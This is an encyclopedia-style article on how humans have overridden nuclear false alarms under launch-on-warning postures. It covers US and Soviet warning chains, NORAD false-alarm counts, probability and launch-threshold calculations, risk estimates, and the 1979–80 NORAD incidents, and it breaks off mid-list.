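# Human override of nuclear false alarms under launch-on-warning postures

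## How a missile warning becomes a launch decision

A nuclear false alarm is a report of a missile attack when no attack is under way. American and Soviet warning systems both produced false alarms during the Cold War, but none led to a launch. In the best-known cases, someone judged the report false and stopped or withheld the response. This human override matters most when a state is ready to fire its own missiles before the incoming ones land, because an undetected mistake could then start a nuclear war. The importance of that person's judgment depends on the state's plans for firing back, the time available and the person's place in the chain of command.

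Plans for firing back differ mainly in how much evidence of an attack they require before launch. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. Launch under attack means firing while the attack is in progress. Retaliation after attack means absorbing the attack and firing back with the forces that survive.

"Launch under attack" has more than one meaning. The National Security Archive (2019) explains in a collection of declassified documents that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as a launch after warning of an attack but before the first impact, which makes it the same as launch on warning. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of American launch plans, told the Archive that the Air Force also had a narrower meaning, for commanders who held authority in advance but had to wait for confirmation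 of an attack. Pavel Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, uses the term for a Soviet plan in which missiles would launch only after the first warheads had exploded on Soviet soil. A sensor error could therefore lead to a launch under the American definition, but under the Soviet plan, as Podvig describes it, an error in the early-warning system could not do so alone.

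### Why a state would want to fire early

An enemy knows where missile silos are and can destroy the missiles inside with accurate enough warheads. According to War on the Rocks, a national-security website, American officials worried during the 1970s that thousands of Soviet land-based missiles could destroy the Minuteman force (the main American intercontinental ballistic missiles, or ICBMs) and its command posts. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) adds that the president might also be dead. There might then be nobody to give orders to the surviving forces.

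Analysts at the aerospace company McDonnell Douglas, whose report is among the National Security Archive's documents, observed that the accuracy of Soviet missiles would not matter if launch on warning had already emptied the American silos. The prospect might also deter a Soviet attack. Harold Brown, then a member of the American arms-control delegation, argued in 1970 that the possibility of a launch on warning would make a strike on the Minuteman fields risky and unattractive. As President Carter's defence secretary, he later supported adding the option to the US war plan, and a Minuteman-only version took effect on 1 October 1979. Planners extended it to bombers and submarines during the 1980s. They also had an offensive motive, because Soviet missile and bomber bases were "time urgent" targets, worth more if American warheads reached them quickly.

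The same documents contain many objections. Around 1960, National Security Council staff pointed out that ballistic missiles, unlike bombers, cannot be recalled, and doubted that any warning system would justify launching them. William Odom, a military officer on Carter's White House staff, wrote in the autumn of 1979 that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the new option was aimed largely at Soviet silos that would already be empty. A 1978 Pentagon study accepted that the option might strengthen deterrence, but argued that policy should not require the president to decide on retaliation in a few minutes, even though he could.

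Much of this argument was about the difference between having the option to launch on warning and depending on it. Analysts at RAND, a research institute close to the Air Force, recommended in 1975 that the United States build the capability, so that no adversary could count on destroying the missiles in their silos, but not depend on it to be able to retaliate. President Reagan's directive NSDD 13 took a similar position. It was not American policy to rely irrevocably on launch on warning, but Soviet planners were to remain unsure what the United States would do. This distinction is harder to maintain after a warning than in a policy document, because the time left to use the option runs out as the warheads approach.

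### Thirty minutes, less what the machinery needs

An ICBM takes about 30 minutes from launch to impact, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a 1980 report by US senators Hart and Goldwater. How much warning a defender gets depends on the sensor. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the American radars of the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes of warning and the infrared satellites that followed gave 25 to 30.

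In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019) worked out a timeline for a Russian attack. The table follows that timeline, and its last column shows whether people or machines carry out each step.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | People or machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the hot rocket plumes and send the data to several command posts at once | Machines |
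| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America | People |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, the president and any advisers within reach join an emergency call | People |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options, and recommends a response | People |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and crews confirm the attack | Both |
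| 10–17 | The president deliberates | People |
| 17–17.5 | The president names an option and proves his or her identity with a code | People |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's war room sends out the launch order | People |
| 20–22 | Missile crews check the order, unlock the missiles and send the launch signals | People |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos | Machines |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | |

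The president has at most seven minutes to decide, and part of that time passes before the evidence is complete. The United States looks for two-sensor confirmation ("dual phenomenology" in official language), which means agreement between two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. On Blair's schedule, the president hears the threat briefing, the options and a recommendation before the ground radars provide any data, and could be five minutes into the decision when they do.

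Other estimates of the president's decision time range from almost nothing to nearly twice as long. A timeline by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington security organisation, gives two or three minutes at best, while an issue brief from the same organisation gives at most twelve. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, estimated three to seven. The estimates probably differ because they subtract different amounts of time for assessing the warning and carrying out the launch. People with inside knowledge have disagreed even about how long the launch procedures take. McDonnell Douglas's analysts allowed Minuteman crews eleven minutes to receive, check and carry out an order, but Blair, who had served on a Minuteman crew in the early 1970s, said it took three at most.

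Submarines can leave much less time for a decision because they can fire from close to the coast. In 1981 the Pentagon examined a case in which only three and a half minutes passed between the first missile breaking the surface and the attacks on American command and communications sites. No combination of systems and procedures then available could assess the warning, obtain a decision and send the order in that time. Launch under attack was therefore least likely to work against the kind of attack that would do most to cut off the leadership.

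The short timeline does not oblige a president to launch. The Congressional Research Service (2018) stresses that even during the Cold War, a massive launch in under 30 minutes was not the president's only option. The time pressure comes from wanting to use the silo-based missiles before an incoming attack destroys them.

### The American chain in 1979–80

Hart and Goldwater described the American system as it stood at the time of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. Warning began with satellites that scanned for the infrared signature of a burning rocket motor and compared it with signatures from earlier Soviet launches. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground can look similar. Operators leaned towards high sensitivity because a less sensitive system might miss a real launch. This produced a stream of irrelevant detections, which were left to later stages to sort out.

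Radars supplied the second kind of evidence by tracking the missile itself. The Ballistic Missile Early Warning System watched for ICBMs. Newer Pave Paws radars watched for missiles from submarines off the east and west coasts, and two older radars in Florida covered the Gulf of Mexico.

Four command posts used the data:

- the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado
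- Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and the land-based missiles
- the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon
- an alternate to the Pentagon centre, at Fort Ritchie in Maryland.

The satellites and Pave Paws radars sent data directly to all four command posts. Every other sensor sent data only to NORAD, whose computers analysed it and passed on the results. In a submarine missile attack, the other three posts could therefore compare NORAD's analysis with data straight from the sensors. In an ICBM attack, they would receive the satellite data directly but the radar data only through NORAD.

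When something ambiguous or threatening appeared, the posts held a conference call at one of three levels. In a missile display conference, duty officers evaluated the data. These calls were routine, with well over a thousand a year, and each ended when NORAD's commander judged whether there was a threat to North America. If he thought a threat was possible, the next level was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior officers, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Participants could also order first steps to help forces survive, such as getting command aircraft ready to take off. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president and all the other senior officials. Nobody had convened one by the time the senators reported in October 1980.

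Machines thus did the detecting, comparing and distributing, while people decided what the data meant and whether to refer it higher. The senators wrote that trained personnel made judgements at every step and that only they could direct any action. That is broadly right, but until the summer of 1980 the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had little to judge before alerting the bomber and tanker crews, because his instructions were to alert them on any indication of a missile attack. After that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. The alert put crews in their aircraft with the engines running, but it did not launch anything, and the command could cancel it.

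Hart and Goldwater also wanted the officers who decide whether an attack is happening to stay separate from those who would respond to it. The two jobs call for different considerations but would be done in the same few minutes of extreme tension. According to Blair, that separation has since weakened. Strategic Command, which took over the nuclear forces from Strategic Air Command, now shares the duty of notifying the president, may start the emergency conference itself, and always presents the options for striking back. The same officer may therefore tell the president how certain the warning is and recommend what to launch.

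### The Soviet chain and the preliminary command

The Soviet chain had more layers. According to Podvig, a satellite alarm went from the command centre at Serpukhov-15, south-west of Moscow, to the command post of the early-warning army, then to the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff, which had the authority to act on it. A computer classified the signal as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. Officers at each level could add an assessment, and those at Serpukhov-15 could also look at the sensor image.

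Some alarms, however, appear to have gone up the chain automatically. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, suggests that once the number of attack indications passed a threshold, the system might send the signal to the top without waiting for anyone to confirm it. An officer lower down could then report that the alarm was false but could not stop it from arriving, so the people above had to weigh his judgement against the alarm. In the American system, NORAD's commander had more control over whether a warning advanced, because moving from a missile display conference to the next level required his judgement that there was a possible threat.

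Once the General Staff had validated an alarm, its duty officer would contact the political and military leaders over a dedicated network. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig thinks the General Secretary almost certainly could not order a launch alone.

If the leaders took the warning seriously, they first issued the preliminary command. In peacetime the Soviet system was physically unable to carry out a launch order, and the preliminary command connected the links so that an order could pass. Podvig notes that the threshold for giving this command was not prohibitively high, because it did not launch anything. The command also authorised a reserve command post to order retaliation if several conditions held, including confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. This backup included Perimeter,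 a system of rockets that could broadcast launch orders. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of the attack, which normally meant nuclear detonations on Soviet territory. Even after that, the leaders could choose not to respond, for example if a single missile looked like an accident.

Geography explains much of the Soviet preference for waiting until an attack had landed before retaliating. The Soviet Union had no radars far forward, so it would detect incoming missiles by radar too late for its leaders to make a decision. Satellites could provide independent evidence of a launch, but leaders who required evidence from both systems would have no more time to decide. In the late 1960s and early 1970s Soviet planners considered launch on warning and rejected it in favour of retaliation after attack. Podvig argues that they could rely on retaliation because American missiles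 of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and because the planned response needed only a small part of the force. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, about 15 per cent of the mobile launchers would survive and could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. From the early 1980s the Soviet Union hardened its missiles and silos so that it could fire during an attack, but leaders were still to give the launch order only after detonations.

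Not everyone accepts this account. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian plans as the warning systems improved, and the 2001 chapter itself described a "launch-on-warning strike" as a main option in Soviet doctrine. The National Security Archive calls Soviet strategy largely undocumented, and Podvig's case relies on interviews and the writings of former insiders. His version does fit the way the command system worked, with its separate preliminary step and its provision for losing the leadership. But he grants that the system technically allowed a launch on warning alone, so the protection depended on leaders following the expected procedure. Even in the 2001 account, a launch order could go out only after a formal "missile attack" signal, and a satellite detection needed radar confirmation before it counted as one.

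### American and Russian postures in 2026

Russia and the United States hold about 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons. Both keep the option of launching on warning, and how either would use it is partly guesswork.

George W. Bush said as a candidate that keeping so many weapons on high alert risked an accidental or unauthorised launch, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack in American planning. Neither changed the readiness of the Minuteman force, the National Security Archive notes. The National Defense Strategy of January 2026 does little to clarify the US launch posture. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* quotes a passage from it that commits the United States to "modernize and adapt" its nuclear forces, with attention to deterrence and the management of escalation.

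The Pentagon has been drafting a new nuclear strategy to replace the 2024 version. According to Mediafax's *NBC News*, a Romanian report of the American broadcaster's story, the draft emphasizes short-range weapons in a regional war with Russia or China and would add to the president's options without removing any. The strategy was still forthcoming in late August, when the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) appeared. If the Mediafax report is accurate, launch under attack remains available, but this is an inference from a leaked plan, not an announced policy.

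In its 2020 doctrine, Russia reserved the right to use nuclear weapons on "receipt of reliable data on the launch of ballistic missiles" attacking its territory or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch or take-off of "air and space attack means", which includes aircraft as well as missiles. Podvig reads these passages as a clear sign that Russia could launch on early-warning data alone. He doubts that it plans to, because such a declaration also serves to make an attacker less certain, and the conditions that led Soviet planners to wait for detonations have not changed. He infers that the basic procedure, with its preliminary command and its wait for confirmation, is probably still in place.

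## How often warnings are false, and how certain a launch decision would have to be

The danger of these postures depends partly on how often warning systems report attacks that are not happening, and on how sure a leader would have to be before firing. NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983 partly answer the first question. A short calculation shows what the required certainty depends on.

### Why a warning system reports things that are not attacks

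American operators accepted many irrelevant detections, from sources such as aurora and solar glare, to avoid missing a launch. Marsh (1985) pointed out in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, that lowering the chance of a missed attack raises the chance of a false alarm, and vice versa. Changing a system's settings therefore cannot reduce both errors, though better sensors can.

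Attacks are so rare that nearly all reports of them will be errors, even if the error rate is tiny. A system that examined a million background signals a day and misread one in a million would produce about one false report a day, and might go decades without a real attack to report.

The American military accepts more false reports where speed matters most. In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 "Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations"*, Hayes (2026) examined a 2011 Strategic Command instruction that the Nautilus Institute, a security research group, obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Regional missiles arrive so quickly that commanders chose the fastest possible warning and accepted an "increased likelihood of false event reports". Warnings of an attack on North America are supposed to be unambiguous. But according to the instruction's comments on warning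 in general, operators can adjust the rate of false reports, while the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

A sensor can also work correctly and still cause a false alarm. In 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and set off a false missile warning, according to the National Security Archive.

### What the public figures count

The three levels of American emergency call give a rough measure of how far false reports escalated. Most stopped at the lowest level, the missile display conference. For 1979, Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences, which dealt with harmless detections or changes to the sensors, and 78 on detections that might threaten North America. For the first half of 1980, they counted 2,159 routine conferences and 69 on possible threats. Marsh obtained totals for seven full years from NORAD.

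| Year | Routine missile display conferences | Missile display conferences on possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over the seven years, duty officers held 999 conferences on possible threats, but there were only six threat assessment conferences, the level that brought in senior officers. Hart and Goldwater gave the reasons for the four in 1979 and 1980, none of which involved an attack. In October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, picked up a rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and falsely reported a submarine missile. In November 1979 simulated data was released inside NORAD's computer system. In March 1980 Soviet forces launched four submarine missiles from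 the Kuril Islands in training, and the projected threat area of one looked unusual. In June 1980 a computer chip failed.

The conference figures may omit some equipment errors. NORAD told the senators that a computer or communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but it had kept no records of such incidents before June 1980.

President Carter had received a much smaller number in March 1978, when Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told him of seven false alarms since 1960, the last in December 1976. Each time, NORAD's commander had reported "no" confidence in the warning. The figures are compatible because they count different things. Conferences on possible threats could concern real Soviet test launches. Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, put these at about 50 to 60 a year and said officers quickly dismissed most of them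 because the missiles were heading elsewhere. Brzezinski did not define his seven, but they were presumably the reports serious enough for NORAD's commander to assess formally.

Definitions also help explain why conferences on possible threats kept increasing after 1980 while threat assessment conferences stopped. Marsh attributed the increase to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. NORAD had also changed its procedure, so that if the sensor site did not confirm the data, the commander would now probably look for a fault before involving more senior officers. The zeros in the table therefore do not show that the equipment had stopped producing errors. GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985) reported that, despite NORAD's repairs, "the false events have not stopped".

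Barrett, Baum and Hostetler write in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013) that NORAD has chosen not to release its false-alarm rates since the mid-1980s. They knew of no American missile attack conference up to 2013. Outsiders cannot tell whether today's sensors produce more or fewer serious false alarms than those of 1979 did.

### From an alarm to the probability of an attack

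Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. Here the calculation begins with the base rate, which is how often real attacks occur, leaving aside any particular warning. Suppose that a real attack would come once in 1,000 years and that the system would always detect it. Suppose also that there are 2.7 serious false alarms a year, which is the rate of Hart and Goldwater's four threat assessment conferences in eighteen months. In 1,000 years, the system would produce one true alarm and 2,700 false ones. The probability that any one of these alarms means an attack is

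1 / (1 + 2,700) ≈ 0.04 per cent.

The eighteen months were unusually bad. NORAD's average for all seven years in the table would give an answer of about 1 in 860.

Now suppose that a second kind of sensor always confirms a real attack and wrongly confirms a false alarm once in 1,000 times. Of the 2,700 false alarms, 2.7 would pass this check. The probability that a confirmed alarm is real becomes

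1 / (1 + 2.7) ≈ 27 per cent.

Confirmation by the second sensor makes the alarm about 700 times as likely to be real, but the alarm is still more likely to be false. This result depends heavily on how often real attacks would occur, which nobody knows. If the rate were one attack per century, a confirmed alarm would have a 79 per cent chance of being real.

A crisis raises the base rate of attack, perhaps steeply. If the chance of an attack in the coming month is 1 per cent and false alarms continue at the same rate, an alarm from one sensor has about a 4 per cent chance of being real. If a second sensor confirms it, the chance is about 98 per cent. A confirmed alarm that would probably be false in a quiet month now looks almost conclusive, even though the sensors are no better. A leader who overestimates the enemy's readiness to attack will therefore trust an alarm too much.

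These calculations assume that the two sensors' errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely. But some causes of error affect both. Simulated data in a shared computer can imitate a whole attack, and satellites and radars may both correctly detect a rocket whose purpose people misunderstand. If a shared cause makes the sensors agree in one false alarm out of 100, the probability that a confirmed alarm in peacetime is real falls from 27 per cent to about 3 per cent.

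| Assumed chance of attack | One sensor | Two sensors with independent errors | Two sensors with a shared cause in 1 false alarm out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime: once in 1,000 years | 0.04% | 27% | 3% |
| Crisis: 1% in the coming month | 4% | 98% | 80% |

American procedures could weaken the two-sensor check in a crisis. In their *Appendix and Supplement*, Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence, and that positive indications from any two were enough for it to report high confidence. Intelligence about a crisis could therefore replace one of the sensors. On the figures in the table, NORAD could then have reported high confidence in an alarm with a 4 per cent chance of being real. That calculation already includes the crisis through the higher base rate, so counting it again as confirmation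 would be a mistake. Blair also found that NORAD feared sabotage enough to treat an unexplained sensor failure during a nuclear crisis as a sign of attack.

Marsh's estimate depends heavily on false alarms being independent. She assumed one serious false alarm a year and calculated how often two would overlap by chance for long enough to permit a launch. For an ICBM attack, the second alarm had to begin within 27 minutes of the first, which left three minutes to carry out the launch order. The probability was 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or 0.000051, which gave an expected wait of about 19,500 years. That figure does not apply to false alarms with a common cause, because they do not need to coincide by chance. If a president was willing to act on one kind of sensor, the wait could be as short as a year.

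### The launch threshold

The launch threshold is the probability of a real attack above which launching at once would do less expected harm than waiting. Let p be the probability that the attack is real, C the harm of starting a nuclear war by mistake, and L the harm a country avoids by firing before impact instead of after.

If leaders launch at once, the expected harm from a mistake is (1 − p) × C. If they wait, the expected harm from firing late is p × L. Launching is better only when

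p × L > (1 − p) × C,

which is the same as

p > C / (C + L).

The right-hand side is the launch threshold, p*. With C = 100 and L = 5, it is 100/105, or about 95 per cent. The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to L, so the units do not matter.

L is easy to overestimate. It covers only what a country loses by firing later with a smaller force, such as the chance to destroy enemy missiles still on the ground. It excludes the damage from the incoming warheads, since firing back cannot stop missiles already in flight. It also excludes any deterrent value of threatening an early launch, because by the time of an alarm the threat has either worked or failed. Someone who believes that retaliation achieves nothing once deterrence has failed would set L at zero, which would raise the threshold to 100 per cent, and no warning could then justify an early launch.

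Submarines lower L because an attacker cannot easily find them at sea. If L were 50 for a country that kept all its missiles in silos and would lose most of them in a first strike, its threshold would be 67 per cent. With enough missiles on hidden submarines, it could still retaliate after losing the silos, so L might fall to 5 and the threshold would rise to 95 per cent. Common Dreams (2015) reported a similar argument from retired American and Russian generals, who said that giving up launch on warning would not destabilise deterrence because both countries have forces that can withstand a first strike. The argument is weaker if the attack might also kill the leaders or cut their links to the submarines, because surviving missiles are of little use without an order to fire.

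A confirmed peacetime alarm has a 27 per cent chance of being real, which is far below the 95 per cent threshold and below even the 67 per cent threshold for the country with only silos. In the crisis example, a confirmed alarm has a 98 per cent chance of being real if the errors are independent, which meets the 95 per cent threshold. If one false alarm in 100 has a shared cause, the chance drops to 80 per cent and the alarm no longer meets it. Leaders in a crisis would have no good way of knowing which figure was closer to the truth.

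Besides launching immediately or waiting for the warheads to land, leaders can sometimes wait for more evidence. If radar data will arrive in five minutes and there will still be time to launch, waiting for the data has almost no downside.

The same reasoning can justify precautions on very weak evidence. Strategic Air Command, for example, used to alert bomber crews on any sign of an attack. Sending crews to their aircraft by mistake does little harm, while losing the bombers would be a disaster. If the loss were 10,000 times worse than the mistake, the threshold for alerting the crews would be about a 0.01 per cent chance of attack. Even an unconfirmed peacetime alarm, at 0.04 per cent, would exceed it.

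### Estimates of the risk of war by mistake

Several researchers have tried to estimate the probability of nuclear war from false-alarm rates, usually with a method from engineering. Hellman explains in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* that analysts can estimate the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened by studying the sequences of events that could lead to it. The nuclear power and spaceflight industries use this method, but he warns that applying it to nuclear deterrence poses significant challenges.

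Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, modelled the steps from warning to launch in a superpower crisis. They found that leaders would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real one unless they adopted launch on warning. They also saw evidence that both superpowers expected a serious crisis to force them to adopt it. Using NORAD's false-alarm data, they estimated that a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

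That 50 per cent applies only if there is a long crisis and both sides adopt launch on warning, so it is not an annual risk of war. Barrett and colleagues note that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how likely a crisis was. Marsh had already criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, and for assuming that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm lasted too long. The second assumption removes the leader's choice to wait, which is part of what such a model needs to estimate.

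Time has a large effect in these models because of how they treat the resolution of alarms. Barrett and colleagues assume that if officers take y minutes on average to resolve an alarm, the chance that it is still unresolved after w minutes is e^(−w/y). Their most likely value for y is 3.5 minutes. About one alarm in 300 would then outlast a 20-minute decision period, which is roughly what their model allows for an ICBM attack on the United States. A submarine attack might leave three minutes, and about 40 per cent of alarms would last longer than that.

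Barrett and colleagues then estimated an annual risk for the United States and Russia together. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of events that could end in a mistaken launch. For each route to a launch, they multiplied the yearly rate of false alarms by the probability that an alarm would reach the leaders and the probability that the leaders would launch. They added up the results for all routes in calm and crisis periods. In calm periods, the model required indications from both satellites and radar, but in a crisis one kind of sensor was enough. Because many inputs were uncertain, they ran the calculation 10,000 times, drawing each input's value from a range.

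The median result was a probability of 0.009 a year, or about once in 110 years. The middle 90 per cent of results ran from 0.0002 to 0.07, or from once in 5,000 years to once in 14. Assuming that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm periods lowered the median to 0.003. The median also fell to 0.003 under the original assumptions if both countries moved their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, which would give leaders more time.

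Barrett and colleagues advise readers to give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular values. They used American false-alarm rates from 1977 to 1983, which were already 30 years old, and treated the Russian system as equivalent to the American one. They based their most likely rate for crises, one in 50 years, on a single example, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They suspected that some of their inputs were too high, but they also left out many ways the system could fail.

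The weakest input is the probability that leaders would launch on a false alarm. No leader has ever done so, so it can't be estimated from past failures. For a crisis, Barrett and colleagues treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. For calm periods, they had one relevant case, the Norwegian rocket alarm of 1995, when Russia did not launch. Under their statistical rule, that single case lowers the average probability of a launch only from one-half to one-third. The one-third figure therefore comes almost entirely from the starting assumption and reflects very little evidence about how leaders behave.

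Other estimates are of a similar size but cover more than false alarms. Barrett and colleagues cite Hellman's estimate of about 1 per cent a year for a failure of deterrence from all causes. *What Are the Odds* (Lundgren, 2018) puts the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 per cent, or a steady risk of at least 1 per cent a year. That estimate includes wars that grew out of a crisis or a conventional conflict as well as those that began with an accident or misperception. The 2013 model took its crisis rates from Hellman, so these figures do not independently support it.

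The absence of such a war does not narrow the estimates much. Barrett and colleagues calculated that 37 years without a mistaken launch, from 1975 to 2012, would rule out only annual probabilities above about 8 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. An annual risk of either 1 in 20 or 1 in 1,000 is compatible with that record.

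## The NORAD alarms of November 1979 and June 1980

The false alarms of 9 November 1979 and of 3 and 6 June 1980 originated in NORAD's computer system. In November, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live warning displays. In June, a faulty chip put false missile counts into the messages that NORAD sent to other command posts. Each time, officers checked the displays against the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, and concluded that there was no attack, but some crews or aircraft had already moved by then.

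### 9 November 1979

NORAD was then testing a new computer system, 427M, and had connected a test computer to the live system. On 9 November 1979, a test scenario of a mass missile attack passed from the test computer into the live system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) contains the memorandum, with its covering notes, in which Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the incident to President Carter. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated. The system also automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

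The simulation realistically followed the pattern of an all-out strike on American command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, according to Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015). In a 2020 document release, the National Security Archive put the number of missiles on the screens at 1,400. Brown mentioned more than 200 submarine missiles, so the larger figure presumably includes ICBMs.

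Officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed within a minute that some of the indications did not fit a real attack, and officers at NORAD began to find inconsistencies at about the same time. Meanwhile, the senior operations officer at the Pentagon's command centre called a threat assessment conference, the emergency call one level below the one that includes the president. The test data ran for three minutes, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*. Brown wrote that the conference judged the warning spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm.

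The attack on NORAD's display could be identified as a simulation because working sensors had not detected it. The infrared satellites and their communication links were operating normally but showed no launches. The radars, also operating normally, had detected none of the 200 submarine missiles on the display. If a satellite or radar had been out of order, the lack of detections from it would have been much weaker evidence.

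Some forces moved before the officers had finished checking the warning. NORAD alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which the president could direct a nuclear war, left Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defence secretary.

### Test software, not a training tape

Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that someone at NORAD had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. The National Security Archive corrected this account in 2012. The simulation was software for testing the 427M computers, and it "was inexplicably transferred into the regular warning display". Versions of the earlier story still circulate, and UPI (2019) described the cause as a missile launch drill. There does seem to have been a tape, because the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had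 gone out by mistake. It also told them that the cause was not an operator's error, but NORAD never ruled that out.

NORAD set up a review board, similar to an aircraft accident board, which investigated the failure for four months. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported the outcome to the Air Force chief of staff. The board had traced the failure to a device called the Message Generator Recorder, but a final test in February 1980 did not reproduce the problem. The cause might have been human error, computer error or both.

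Nobody could reproduce the November fault, so it was hard to be sure it had been removed. Brown had assured Carter that month that it could not happen again, because NORAD would no longer connect the test computer to the main system without coordinating in advance and warning everyone concerned. But test data entered the warning system as real data twice more, on 5 and 6 March 1980. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes both cases. On 5 March, during trials of a new Pave Paws radar on the west coast, the site's computer treated a simulated target as a real one. On 6 March, a switch at a satellite ground station in Australia was in the wrong position during a test. The Joint Chiefs' staff blamed the operator there, while a Pentagon under-secretary wrote that staff in the United States had given the wrong order.

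Nobody alerted any forces on either day. A general was supervising each test at NORAD, and for the second one the participants had 72 hours' notice, warning lights on the displays and an open telephone line. These precautions made the mistakes harmless but did not prevent them. The false reports also came from a radar site and a satellite ground station, where officers would normally look for evidence that a warning was false. If officers had not had advance notice, the check that had exposed the November simulation might have seemed to confirm these reports.

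### Conflicting accounts of the November alarm

According to a headline in the National Security Archive's 2020 release, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", which would mean that the officers responsible for judging the warning were badly wrong. The Air Force Historical Foundation also gives eight minutes and uses almost the same words, but reports that NORAD was confident that no strategic attack was under way.

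The Foundation's version is much more plausible. Brown wrote that the officers on the conference call had rejected the warning by then. If NORAD had confirmed an attack, a missile attack conference with the president would have followed, and Hart and Goldwater reported that none had ever taken place. The headline is probably missing a "no". The difference between Brown's six minutes and NORAD's eight may only be the time between the officers' conclusion and NORAD's formal assessment.

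Sources disagree about whether nuclear forces went on alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered nuclear forces to a higher state of alert. But according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, missile crews went to their highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, also reports that the bomber and missile forces were on full alert.

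Brown's account is the earliest and came from the official with the best access to the facts, though he was also trying to reassure the president. Strategic Air Command's old rule of alerting bomber crews on any sign of attack may count against it. If the rule already applied in November, a display full of missiles should have sent the crews to their aircraft. Brown later described this step as a precaution that the command took even on ambiguous data, so he may not have counted it as an alert of nuclear forces, though that would explain only the bombers and not the missile crews.

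### 3 and 6 June 1980

NORAD continuously tested its lines to the other command posts by sending them messages in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In May and June 1980, a chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began to fail and replaced some of the zeros with 2s. Both the digits that changed and the command posts that received the errors were random.

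The first sign of trouble came on 28 May, when 2,020 missiles appeared on Strategic Air Command's display for six seconds. Nobody took any alert action. The alarm on 3 June began at 2.26 a.m. Washington time and lasted about half an hour. The table uses the timings Brown gave Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980).

| Minutes after the first false display | What happened |
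|---|---|
| 0 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2 submarine missiles, then 200 |
| Under 2 | The command sends crews to their aircraft to start the engines |
| 6 | The command's display shows 2,020 ICBMs |
| 12 | The Pentagon's display begins to show 200 submarine missiles, and the duty officer calls a missile display conference |
| Shortly afterwards | The Pentagon's display shows 220 ICBMs, all of which have supposedly landed, and the duty officer moves to a threat assessment conference |
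| 32 | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 | Strategic Air Command ends its alert |

Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD at the start, and NORAD's staff said they had no indication of any launch. They could not see what the other posts were seeing, because the data on NORAD's own display bypassed the faulty equipment and NORAD could not view the messages it sent out.

Hart and Goldwater found that officers at all the command posts realised within minutes that the data were wrong. They had made three observations:

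- the satellites and radars had detected no missiles
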